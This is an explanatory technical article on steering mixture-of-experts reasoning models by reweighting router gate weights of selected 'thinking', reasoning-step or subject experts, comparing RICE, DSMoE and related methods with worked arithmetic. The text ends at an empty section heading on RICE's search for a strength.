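# Steering reasoning models through their thinking experts: how it is done and how far it carries across subjects and model sizes

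## How a mixture-of-experts reasoning model works and where it can be steered

A mixture-of-experts model is a language model whose layers each contain many small sub-networks, called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small component in each layer, called the router, scores the experts and selects the few that will run. Two well-known reasoning models with this design are DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released a few months later.

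Wang, Chen and colleagues at Tencent and Zhejiang University (2025) proposed a way to change how such models reason without retraining them. In *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, they looked for the experts whose activity coincides most closely with the start of a model's reasoning, then increased the weight of two of them while the model ran. They named the method RICE, for Reinforcing Cognitive Experts. The effect of such an edit is easiest to see by following one token through one layer.

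### One token in one layer

A token travels through the model as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. In DeepSeek-R1 the list has 7,168 entries. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens and then passes the result, u, to a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has many small feed-forward networks in place of one large one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the procedure for DeepSeek-V3, whose base version DeepSeek trained further to make R1:

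1. The router compares u with a stored vector for each expert and gives expert i a score sᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the experts with the highest scores. The others do not run.
3. It divides each selected expert's score by the sum of all the selected scores. The result is the expert's gate weight gᵢ, its share in the layer's sum. The gate weights add up to one.
4. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its gate weight and adds everything up.

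In symbols, with both sums running over the selected experts only:

h = u + E₀(u) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(u), where gᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

Here Eᵢ(u) is the output of expert i, and E₀ is a shared expert, which runs for every token.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the router selects two. A and B run, with gate weights of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each expert's output is a list as long as u, but this example follows a single entry. If that entry is 3 in u, 2 in A's output and −4 in B's, the experts contribute 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−4) = 0.5, and the layer passes on 3.5 (leaving the shared expert aside). If B's gate weight is multiplied by four, the experts contribute 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, and the layer passes on 0.5. This changes the input to every later layer without changing any of the model's parameters.

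Multiplying C's gate weight would have done nothing, because the router did not select C and its weight is zero. An edit after selection can only change how much the selected experts contribute. Bringing in an expert that the router left out requires raising its score before selection. DeepSeek-V3 adds a small correction to each expert's score for selection, but computes the gate weights from the uncorrected scores. Training raises the correction for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones. RICE edits the gate weights and does not change which experts are selected in that layer.

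The router is a tiny part of the model. In each layer of DeepSeek-V3, it has about 1.8 million parameters, while the experts have 11.3 billion, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025).

### Shared experts and the size of the models

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue for shared experts in *DeepSeekMoE*. Processing tokens sent to different experts still requires some common knowledge, and without a shared expert, several experts would each have to learn it. The same design splits experts into smaller ones. With 16 experts of which two run, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and running eight keeps the amount of computation the same but raises the number of combinations above 4.4 billion. The researchers hoped each small expert would specialize more narrowly.

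Developers still disagree about whether shared experts help. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) reports that models without one tend to underperform, whereas *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) found equal or worse results with one across more than 2,000 training runs on models of up to 6.6 billion parameters. A shared expert runs at every token, so a record of when it runs gives no information about reasoning. RICE therefore considers only the experts that the router can select.

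Because most experts are inactive for any given token, these models have two sizes. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token, determines how much computation it needs. The figures for Qwen3-235B below come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 has the same dimensions as DeepSeek-V3.

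| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 235 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion (5.5%) | 22 billion (9.4%) |
| Layers | 61, the first three without experts | 94 |
| Experts per layer, shared ones aside | 256 | 128 |
| Selected per token | 8 (3.1%) | 8 (6.25%) |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | none |

The share of active parameters is larger than the share of active experts because some parts of the model, such as attention, run for every token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against confusing the two percentages. It also reports that the newer Qwen3.5-397B has 512 experts per layer and runs ten of them for each token, plus a shared expert.

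Researchers identify an expert by its layer and its number within the layer, so (39, 182) is expert 182 in layer 39. DeepSeek-R1 has 58 × 256 = 14,848 such experts, and RICE amplifies two of them.

### What a reasoning model writes before it answers

A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives an answer. DeepSeek-R1 puts this working between an opening and a closing thinking tag, then writes the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes this behavior to reinforcement learning on a precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek rewarded the precursor equally for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning inside the tags, but did not teach it how to reason. During training, the text between the tags grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to check earlier steps and try other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.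 Qwen3-235B can answer with or without written working because its developers trained it to have both a thinking and a non-thinking mode.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often signal that the model is reconsidering what it has written. Such words and the tags are thinking markers, and researchers can examine what the router is doing where they appear in the text. A thinking expert is an expert chosen because its use is tied to these markers (Wang and colleagues write "cognitive expert").

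Long reasoning can go wrong in two ways. Overthinking means spending more tokens on a problem the model has in effect already solved, typically by re-checking its answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first comprehensive study of overthinking. It showed that reasoning models used far more tokens than conventional ones to add 2 and 3. Underthinking means dropping a line of thought before working it through. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that reasoning models switch to a new approach much more often in answers that turn out wrong. Several members of the RICE team had worked on both studies, and the team presented RICE as a remedy for both problems.

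The evidence on underthinking is correlational, and problem difficulty could explain part of it. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found more premature switching on harder problems, which models are also more likely to get wrong. It identifies the fault as leaving a promising approach too soon, rather than switching often, since giving up a hopeless approach is sensible. Shorter reasoning may mean that the model did less needless checking or that it gave up early, so length can't be used to tell whether a model checks too much or gives up too soon.

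### Steering, training and prompting

Steering at inference time means changing a model's internal computation while it generates text, without changing its stored parameters. Training changes the parameters, but it needs examples or a reward signal and many rounds of updates, which is a large undertaking for a model of 671 billion parameters. Prompting changes only the input text, for instance by adding an instruction to finish each idea before starting another. Some methods instead lower the probability of words such as "Alternatively" when the model picks its next token.

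Editing gate weights changes neither the prompt nor the list of permitted words, and removing the multiplier restores the original model. The method also needs little preparation. Wang and colleagues first ran the model on a set of problems, recorded which experts the router selected at each token, and ranked the experts by how strongly their use coincided with thinking markers.

### Why experts looked like a handle

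All this assumes that an expert has a recognisable function. If an expert contributes mainly to deliberation, giving it more weight might produce more or better deliberation. But if the router chooses experts by the text of the token, an expert that always runs at the opening thinking tag may just be the expert for that tag.

Early findings supported the second picture. *OpenMoE* (2024) compared routing across books, code, web text and other sources and found little specialisation by subject, but routing did depend on the individual token. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended, and "have", "has" and "had" clustered in one expert. Another expert seemed to specialise in mathematics and code, but it received a disproportionate share of equals signs and line breaks, which are common in both. The pattern also appeared in an early DeepSeek model, though not in Mixtral,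 from the French company Mistral.

There were reasons to expect newer models to behave differently. Developers add pressure during training to keep all experts busy, and if that pressure applies within each text, the model has to spread the tokens of a chemistry text across experts as evenly as those of any other. DeepSeek-V3's developers relaxed this pressure. They compared two 16-billion-parameter models on three kinds of text and found more specialisation in the one trained without the usual balancing penalty.

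In February 2025, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues tested whether a word's meaning affects which experts DeepSeek-R1 selects (*Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*). They used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. They asked the model to define the word in each sentence, then counted how many of the selected experts the two sentences had in common. If selection depended only on the token, this count should be the same whether or not the meanings matched.

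To compare models, Olson and colleagues corrected for the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections of 8 experts out of 256, as in DeepSeek-R1, share 0.25 experts on average, while two selections of 2 out of 8, as in Mixtral, share 0.5. The researchers subtracted this chance value from the observed overlap and divided by the largest possible excess over chance. Four shared experts in DeepSeek-R1 therefore give (4 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25), or about 0.48. On this scale, the overlap was lower when the meanings differed, and the gap was widest in the intermediate layers. The gap was also statistically significant in both Mixtral models, but it was larger in DeepSeek-R1. The researchers say they cannot tell whether this is due to DeepSeek-R1's training or its larger number of experts.

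A second experiment came closer to the evidence RICE requires. Olson and colleagues recorded DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in a simulated laboratory and trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer to break its hidden states down into recurring features. One feature was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", and the router sent most of these tokens to the same handful of experts. This is suggestive, but it rests on illustrative examples from one layer and one environment. Without the autoencoder, the experts most used for "Wait" also appeared for "reactor" and "microscope".

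Work from 2026 suggests that the two pictures describe different depths of the network. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) found that routing depends mainly on token identity in the input layers and much more on context in the middle layers. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) reports a similar shift in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In the early layers, the word "apple" goes to much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the experts increasingly differ in later layers. The *OpenMoE* team, by contrast, had seen no significant differences across layers, and so plotted the third expert layer by default. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* attributes that earlier finding to insufficient training, but the reason for the conflict is not settled.

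Thinking experts can exist only if routing responds to context, but such routing does not establish that any expert specializes in reasoning. Wang and colleagues call their cognitive expert "a hypothetical construct" and offer only empirical support for it.

### The test sets and the dispute

That support consists of scores on a few standard tests. One is AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 competition problems a year, each with a numerical answer. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a ten-point gain means three more problems solved. Because AIME has so few problems, *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), a study of faster routing, repeated AIME 2024 more times than its other tests.

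GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing yields 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it includes only questions that two experts answered correctly and a majority of skilled non-experts got wrong. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology, so a single biology question moves the biology score by more than five points.

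The other two sets are larger. MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each. Do, Le and Tran (2026) used MMLU-Pro in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* to look for experts tied to a subject instead of to thinking.

Wang and colleagues claim that amplifying two thinking experts makes large reasoning models more accurate without any training, and that the benefit extends to problems and subjects not used to find the experts. In April 2026, Do and colleagues objected that thinking experts vary substantially across samples and subjects, which could keep the method from generalising, and that the method had so far been limited to extremely large models.

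## Choosing which experts to steer

Before editing the gate weights, researchers must choose which of the model's experts to steer, and DeepSeek-R1 has 14,848. Testing each one separately would take thousands of full runs, so researchers first rank the experts with a score computed from a record of the routing. RICE compares this record with the positions of thinking markers, and a method from November 2026 compares it with the role of each sentence in the reasoning. DSMoE (Domain Steering Mixture of Experts), which Do and colleagues proposed in April 2026, compares it with the informative words in questions on one subject.

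Each of these scores measures how closely an expert's use coincides with something in the text, and none depends on whether the model's answers are correct. A high score makes an expert a candidate for steering, but only an experiment can show whether amplifying it helps.

### Thinking markers

Wang and colleagues choose thinking experts in four steps:

1. They run the model on a set of problems and record which experts the router selects at every token. For mathematics, they used DeepSeek-R1's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For physics, chemistry and biology, they used its answers to GPQA Diamond.
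2. For each expert, they count how often it ran in total and how often it ran at each thinking marker.
3. They turn these counts into a score for each pair of expert and marker, called normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI).
4. They combine the scores for three markers into one, rank the experts and keep the first few.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) comes from information theory, and linguists use it to find words that belong together. "Puerto" and "Rico" appear side by side far more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, so the pair has a high PMI. In RICE, an expert takes the place of one of the words. PMI then compares how often the expert runs at the marker with how often it runs overall:

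PMI = log₂ [ p(expert | marker) / p(expert) ]

A PMI of 0 means that the expert runs at the marker just as often as it does overall. Each additional point means that it runs there twice as often again. Since PMI has no fixed maximum, RICE divides it by the highest value it could take for an expert and a marker that coincide this often:

nPMI = PMI / −log₂ p(marker and expert)

The result ranges from −1, for an expert that never runs at a marker, to +1, for an expert that runs at every marker and nowhere else. Zero means the expert's activity is unrelated to the marker.

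A reasoning model normally writes one opening and one closing tag per answer, so the number of tags equals the number of problems, M. Let T be the total number of tokens, K the number of tokens at which the expert ran, and k the number of tags at which it ran. Then:

nPMI = [ log₂(k/M) + log₂(T/K) ] / log₂(T/k)

Suppose that the model answers 30 problems and uses 9,219 tokens for each, the average that Wang and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024. T is then 276,570. Take an expert that runs at all 30 opening tags. The first term is log₂(30/30) = 0, and the denominator is log₂(276,570/30), or about 13.17. Only K remains, the expert's total use:

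| Total uses of the expert (K) | Uses per answer | PMI | nPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (only at the opening tags) | 1 | 13.17 | 1 |
| 300 | 10 | 9.85 | 0.75 |
| 8,643 (one token in 32) | 288 | 5.00 | 0.38 |

An expert in DeepSeek-R1 runs on one token in 32 on average, because the router selects 8 of the 256 experts in each layer. All three experts in the table run at every opening tag, so their scores differ only because some also run on other tokens.

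### Why RICE subtracts two of the markers

The final score adds the nPMI for the opening tag and subtracts the other two:

score = nPMI(opening tag) − nPMI(closing tag) − nPMI("Alternatively")

Wang and colleagues noticed that some experts scored highly with both tags. They took these experts to be broadly involved in reasoning rather than specialized in starting it. Subtracting the closing-tag score moves these experts down the ranking, along with any that handle tags as formatting, whatever the tags enclose.

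The RICE paper does not explain why it subtracts "Alternatively", but earlier work by several of the same researchers suggests a reason. The word often marks a switch to a new approach, and *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* reports that wrong answers contained 418% more such switches than correct ones and were 225% longer. Two smaller reasoning models, used as judges, rated more than 70% of the wrong answers as including at least one line of thought that could have led to the right result. This method of judging was about 82% accurate on 90 test cases. An expert tied to "Alternatively" may therefore contribute to underthinking, the habit of abandoning good ideas, and amplifying that expert could make the problem worse. The subtraction makes RICE less likely to choose such an expert but does not reduce the expert's weight.

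"Alternatively" is a less precise marker than the tags because an answer may contain it many times or never, so M in the formula has to become the number of times the word occurs. RICE counts every occurrence, though not all of them mark a real change of approach. The underthinking study used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether such expressions in each answer signalled a new line of thought or were only a matter of style.

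To illustrate the combined score, suppose two experts each run 300 times in total, including at all 30 opening tags, which gives both an opening-tag score of 0.75. The first never runs at a closing tag or at "Alternatively", so it scores −1 for each, and subtracting those scores raises its total to 2.75. The second also never runs at "Alternatively" but runs at all 30 closing tags, so its total is 0.75 − 0.75 + 1 = 1. Never running at the other two markers can therefore add more to the total than a strong association with the opening tag. Even the average-use expert from the table would score 2.38 if it never ran at either.

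### What the RICE formulas imply

Two consequences follow from this arithmetic. Both are inferences from the formulas and not findings of the RICE experiments.

The first is that the opening-tag score rests on one observation per problem. The record of AIME 2024 covers more than a quarter of a million tokens but only 30 opening tags, and the biology record has 19. These observations are also very alike, since the token is always the same and only the question before it changes, so they do little to distinguish an expert for the start of reasoning from an expert for that particular token. Eight experts run in each of DeepSeek-R1's 58 mixture-of-experts layers, so 464 run at any one tag. If the router selected the same 464 every time, this part of the score would rank them only by how seldom they run elsewhere.

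PMI is known to handle small counts poorly. *Appropriately Incorporating Statistical Significance in PMI* (Damani and Ghonge, 2013) notes that it uses relative probabilities and ignores the absolute amount of evidence. In the example above, an expert that ran only once in the whole record, at an opening tag, would have a PMI of 13.17, the same as the expert that ran at all 30 opening tags and nowhere else. Normalising helps, but the one-time expert still gets an nPMI of 0.73, almost level with an expert that ran at every opening tag and at 270 other tokens. Damani and Ghonge also compared association measures on four tests of word meaning, and nPMI did better than plain PMI on one and worse on three. Word meaning is only distantly related to routing, so these results are a reason to check the ranking of experts but don't prove it wrong.

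The subtracted terms are even more fragile. If just one use of the expert with 300 uses and a total of 2.75 fell on a closing tag, its closing-tag score would jump from −1 to 0.27, because one tag in 30 is far above its usual rate of one token in 922. Its total would fall to about 1.5. Chance can also raise an expert's total. An expert that ran at random on one token in 32 would miss all 30 closing tags about 39% of the time and gain a full point as a result. Both score changes assume that a count of zero scores −1, as the definition implies. Recording more problems would make such accidents less important.

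The second consequence is that the higher an expert's opening-tag score, the fewer tokens at which RICE can amplify it. RICE acts only on experts that the router has already selected, so an expert that runs almost exclusively at the opening tag can be amplified at almost no other token. The expert at the top of the table would be amplified once per answer, the one below it ten times, and the average-use expert about 288 times.

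A change at one token could still affect a whole answer, because attention lets every later token draw on what the model computed at the tag. But amplifying an expert that is active only at the tag would change how the reasoning begins without involving the expert in the rest, which is not what "reinforcing" an expert suggests. Rank alone is not enough to tell which row of the table an expert resembles. The counts also come from unedited answers, and once the edit changes what the model writes, the router may select the expert more or less often.

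### Reasoning steps

Deliberation is spread over thousands of tokens, most of them far from any tag, so *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) classified the whole text of the reasoning. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and were not involved in RICE. They call the chosen experts "behavior-associated". A plainer name is reasoning-step experts, because the router selects them unusually often during one kind of step.

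They collected answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers of 128 experts, and recorded the routing as the model wrote. There were 330 answers from each of six sources, covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. They split each answer into sentences or clauses, with a median length of 16 tokens. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then read each segment together with the full answer and gave it one of six labels:

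| Label | What the segment does | Where the boundary lies |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Proposes how to proceed | Carrying out the proposal is execution |
| Execution | Derives a new result | Judging an existing step is reflection |
| Restatement | Repeats the problem or an earlier result | Bringing in outside knowledge is fact |
| Fact | Invokes a theorem, formula or definition | Deriving something new from it is execution |
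| Reflection | Checks, questions or revises earlier work | Stating what to do next is planning |
| Conclusion | Gives a result or closes part of the problem | Voicing doubt about a result is reflection |

GPT-5.5 needs the full answer to label each segment, because the same equation can be a new deduction in one place, a remembered formula in another and a repetition in a third. The labels describe a segment's purpose, whether or not its content is correct. Every token takes the label of its segment.

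To score an expert, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng subtract its overall rate of selection from its rate during one kind of step, within the same dataset:

score = p(selected | kind of step, dataset) − p(selected | dataset)

If the router selects an expert at 20% of planning tokens and 6% of all tokens, the expert's planning score is 0.14. Both rates come from the same dataset, so an expert that the router often selects for computer code, for example, doesn't look like a planning expert just because the code answers contain a lot of planning. The researchers rank the experts separately in each layer.

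A difference and a ratio can rank the same experts differently. Suppose one expert is active on 30% of planning tokens and 20% of all tokens, while another is active on 1% of planning tokens and 0.01% of all tokens. The difference score ranks the first higher, at 0.10 against 0.0099. PMI would rank the second higher, because its rate rises a hundredfold while the first expert's rises by only half. For the opening tag, the three experts in the RICE table would have difference scores of about 1.00, 1.00 and 0.97, whereas their nPMI scores range from 1 to 0.38. The penalty for being active on other tokens therefore comes from RICE's choice of formula, and other ways of ranking experts by association can avoid it.

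This score, like RICE's counts, depends only on whether an expert is selected, not on its gate weight. An expert could therefore rank highly while contributing very little to the layer's output. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng checked for this and found that the ten highest-ranked experts for planning, reflection or conclusion received between 15% and 23% of the gate weight, whereas ten average experts out of 128 would receive about 8%.

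The procedure depends on the router responding to a sentence's role and not just its words. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a token's label from the router's 128 scores in one layer. They measured success with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common labels equally. The classifier reached 0.608 on problems it had not seen, compared with 0.096 for always guessing the most common label. Wording explained only part of this result. When the researchers classified whole segments, a classifier using router scores reached 0.709 and one using word frequencies reached 0.566. Dropping the first five tokens of each segment, where a telltale word such as "Wait" would usually appear, lowered the result only from 0.693 to 0.677 on segments long enough for the test.

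This is better evidence than RICE has that routing follows the course of the reasoning. It also rests on far more observations, about 530,000 labelled segments from the six sources. Segments from the same answer are not independent of one another, but every kind of step has more than 30 examples.

The labels are the weak point because they all come from one automatic annotator, and Wang, Fayyaz and Peng report no comparison with human judgment. They acknowledge that the boundary between planning and reflection is the least certain, since a sentence can both express a doubt and propose a check. "Let me check again" counts as planning in their scheme, though many readers would call it reflection. A different annotator or different definitions could produce a different list of experts.

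Reading for meaning avoids errors that counting marker words such as "wait" would make. After a trial on 20 answers, the researchers revised their definitions so that an opening word alone could not make a segment reflection. Under the final definitions, a word count would miss the 29% of reflection segments that contain no expression of doubt, and would wrongly count the 13% of execution segments that contain one as reflection.

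After ranking the experts, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng chose which to edit by trying individual experts and combinations on a separate set of development problems for each test. They then kept the best choice fixed for the test itself. For AIME 2026, the development set was 15 problems from other competitions. The chosen groups can be large, and in one experiment they edited 200 planning experts, about 3% of all the experts in the model.

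### Subject questions

Do and colleagues look for subject experts, which the router selects unusually often for the informative tokens of a subject such as chemistry. Their method, DSMoE, starts from the text of the questions in MMLU-Pro, which are sorted by subject, and leaves out the answers. It needs neither thinking markers nor written reasoning.

The first task is to find the informative tokens. In principle, a token is informative if deleting it would noticeably change the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Deleting every token in turn would require a separate run for each, so Do and colleagues estimate the effect from gradients. The model represents each token at its input as a list of numbers, the embedding e. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss L would change if each of those numbers rose slightly. The token's score is:

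r = ‖ e ⊙ ∇L ‖₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The double bars mean squaring the products, adding the squares and taking the square root. If a token's embedding were (2, −1) and its gradient (0.3, 0.4), the products would be 0.6 and −0.4, and the score would be √(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.72.

This only roughly approximates the effect of deleting a token. The usual estimate of how the loss changes when an embedding is set to zero adds the products together, which here gives a change of only 0.2 because the two partly cancel. Squaring prevents the cancellation, so a token can score highly even if removing it would change little overall. The results still look sensible. In five mathematics questions that Do and colleagues examined with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the high scores fell on mathematical expressions and key terms.

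A cut-off then labels the highest-scoring share p of the tokens as informative and the rest as common. With p = 0.2, the top fifth counts as informative. The researchers found that values of p between 0.15 and 0.5 worked well.

The second task is to score the experts. For each one, DSMoE multiplies how often it runs on the subject's questions by its preference for informative tokens:

g = p(expert runs) × [ p(informative | expert runs) − p(common | expert runs) ]

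Suppose expert A runs on 10% of the tokens in chemistry questions, and 70% of those tokens are informative. Its score is 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.040. Expert B runs on 4% of the tokens, of which 90% are informative, so its score is 0.04 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.032. A ranks higher because it runs on more tokens, even though a larger share of B's tokens are informative. Ranking by PMI between expert and informative token would put B first.

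Do and colleagues intend the score to penalise experts that are often active but process only common tokens, but the formula also penalises experts that process some informative ones. Every token is either informative or common, so the bracket is positive only when more than half of an expert's tokens are informative. With p = 0.2, an expert that processed tokens indiscriminately would have a bracket of 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. An expert with twice the expected share of informative tokens, 40%, would still have −0.20. When the bracket is negative, frequent use lowers the score. At −0.20, an expert that runs on 10% of tokens scores −0.020, while one that runs on 1% scores −0.002. The choice of p therefore affects both how many tokens count as informative and how many experts score higher when they are used more often.

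Neither formula compares one subject with another. A token counts as informative in a chemistry question if it matters to the model's predictions there, even if the same word would matter just as much in a history question. An expert that prefers informative tokens of every kind would therefore score high in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The DSMoE score can identify experts that are useful for reading chemistry questions, but showing that they are specific to chemistry requires a comparison across subjects. The difference score of Wang, Fayyaz and Peng includes a similar comparison across kinds of step, because it subtracts the expert's rate over all of them.

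DSMoE also assumes that the experts that matter when a model reads a question are the ones worth amplifying when it answers. This is plausible for subject knowledge, because terms from the question tend to recur in the answer. It is less obvious for planning or checking, which rarely appear in a question.

### What each procedure needs

| | Thinking experts (RICE) | Reasoning-step experts | Subject experts (DSMoE) |
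|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The model's own answers | The model's own answers | Questions only |
| Added information | Thinking markers, already in the answers | A step label for every sentence | The subject of each question |
| Extra computation | Counting | A second language model to label the text | Gradients |
| Comparison | Ratio of rates | Difference between rates | Frequency times preference |
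| Experts chosen | Two | 200 in one experiment | About 1% of the total |

RICE has the simplest requirements, but it works only for a model that marks its thinking. If a model answers without an opening tag, RICE has nothing to count. Step labels don't depend on tags, so a researcher could apply them to any model that writes out its working, provided the annotator is reliable. DSMoE works for models with or without visible reasoning, but its user must know the subject in advance and compute gradients, which takes considerably more memory than running the model. Do and colleagues nevertheless argue that their selection takes less computation than RICE's. By their count, it needs one pass through the model per question, while RICE needs one for every thinking token the model generates.

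Researchers use accuracy to decide how many experts to keep, since no score determines that number. Wang and colleagues chose two by comparing accuracy on AIME 2024, the same 30 problems they had used to identify the mathematics experts. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng used separate development problems, which guards against choosing a group that just happens to suit the test. Do and colleagues tried five group sizes on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro with gpt-oss-20b. Groups of 20 and 30 experts raised accuracy from the original model's 76.4% to 78.7% and 77.4%, respectively, while groups of 5, 10 and 50 lowered it. The best group contained 2.6% of the model's 768 experts, well above the 1% that Do and colleagues recommend as a general rule.

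## Editing the router and setting the strength

Once researchers have a list of experts, they must decide how to change the router's use of them, and by how much. An edit can change the gate weights alone or the selection as well, and researchers have used four:

- RICE multiplies the gate weight of an expert that the router has already selected.
- DSMoE multiplies router weights and then renormalises them, which means rescaling them so that they again sum to one.
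- Wang, Fayyaz and Peng force experts into or out of the selection.
- Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, add a constant to an expert's score before the router selects.

### Four edits in one layer

In the earlier example, the layer's experts A to D have scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Two experts run, so A has a gate weight of 75% and B has 25%. The table shows the gate weights after each edit, first for a target that was already running (B) and then for one that was not (C).

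| Edit | Target is B | Target is C |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the gate weight by 4 | A 75%, B 100% (sum 175%) | No change |
| Multiply by 4 and renormalise | A 43%, B 57% | No change if done after selection; A 60%, C 40% if done before |
| Force the expert in | A 50%, B 50% | A 50%, C 50% |
| Add 2 to the raw score | A 29%, B 71% | A 45%, C 55% |

The last row assumes a router like Qwen3's, which computes a raw score for each expert and converts the scores into shares with the softmax function. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Adding a constant s to one expert's raw score therefore multiplies its share, relative to every other expert's, by eˢ, which is about 7.4 for s = 2.

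RICE's edit is the most restricted in where it applies, because it only acts on experts the router has already selected. It can also be made the strongest, because the expert's weight has no cap.

DSMoE's edit is less clear. Do and colleagues say they multiply an expert's "weight (or logit)", but these are different operations. Gate weights are never negative, so a multiplier of 5 always strengthens the expert. A logit is a raw score that can be negative, so the same multiplier can strengthen or weaken the expert. Multiplying a logit of 1 by 5 raises the expert's relative share about 55 times (e⁴), while multiplying −1 by 5 cuts it by the same factor and may push the expert out of the selection. Their description of the computing overhead suggests they edit logits, since they say they compute the edited weights once and store them. However, their code builds on RICE's, which edits gate weights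 after selection. Until someone settles this, a multiplier of 5 in DSMoE can't be compared with a multiplier of 5 in RICE.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng force an expert in by setting its score just above the highest in its layer, or force it out by setting its score just below the lowest. The router then selects and weights experts as usual, so a forced-in expert gets about the same weight as the expert the router had scored highest and can't dominate the layer. Forcing A out of the example layer makes B and C run instead, with weights of 67% and 33%. The researchers force in no more experts than the layer normally runs, and they leave shared experts alone. Because forcing has no multiplier, the only way to make the edit stronger is to apply it to more experts or to more of the text.

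In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that forcing an expert in is more drastic than forcing one out. Forcing an expert in takes up one of the few places in the layer, whereas forcing one out removes one of many candidates. Forcing an expert in also ignores context, so in one of their experiments, an expert that gpt-oss-20b normally selected for as few as 35% of the tokens in English mathematics texts would run on every token.

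Adding a constant to an expert's raw score changes both whether the router selects it and how much weight it gets. A small constant brings in only experts that narrowly missed selection. A large one works much like forcing, except that the expert's weight keeps growing as the constant increases. Athmaram and colleagues added 8 to the raw score of one expert in each of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The target expert's gate weight was then about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that the router ranks first without intervention.

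They also tested whether extra weight matters once the expert is running. Their target experts were those the model uses for the colon in a clock time such as 10:30. With a constant of 6, the target already ranked first in every edited layer, so a larger constant could not improve its rank. Raising the constant to 8 still increased the probability of a clock-time token from 0.139 to 0.457. By the softmax formula, an expert with a weight of 0.96 at a constant of 8 would have had a weight of about 0.76 at 6, so a moderate increase in weight went with a roughly threefold increase in the token's probability.

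The same constant can have a weak effect in one model and an overwhelming effect in another, because routers have different ranges of raw scores. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore measured the constant in standard deviations of each layer's scores. They found that about half a standard deviation usually worked best and that larger values probably disrupted the weighting. The choice of layers mattered even more. Moving the edit slightly outside the middle layers turned small gains into clear losses.

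No strength setting will help if the expert lacks the input it needs. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) identified experts involved in recalling particular facts. Switching them off made GLM-4.5-Air, which has 5,760 selectable experts, fail on 48% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Adding a fixed amount to the router's scores for such experts did not improve recall. The researchers think this is because the experts depend on information from earlier layers, which a change to the router does not supply.

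### What a multiplier of 64 does

RICE's standard multiplier is 64. Suppose the eight selected experts in a layer of DeepSeek-R1 have equal gate weights of 1/8. Multiplying one weight by 64 raises it to 8. The other seven still add up to 0.875, so the weights now sum to 8.875 instead of 1.

RICE normally doesn't renormalise the weights after this change, so the chosen expert contributes 64 times as much as before and the other seven contribute the same amount as before. Renormalising would give the chosen expert 8/8.875 of the total weight, or about 90%, which is only about seven times its original share. Each of the others would drop from 12.5% to about 1.4%.

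For any starting weight g and multiplier β, the renormalised weight is:

g′ = βg / (1 + (β − 1)g)

The renormalised weight cannot exceed 1, however large the multiplier β is. Raising β from 64 to 512 increases the weight in the example from 0.90 to 0.99. Without renormalisation, the same change increases it from 8 to 64.

Gate weights are unequal in practice, so the same multiplier produces a stronger edit on some tokens than on others. An expert that starts with a weight of 0.02 ends up at 1.28 without renormalisation, or at 57% of the total weight with it. The edit is strongest where the router already gave the expert a large weight.

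### RICE's search for a strength

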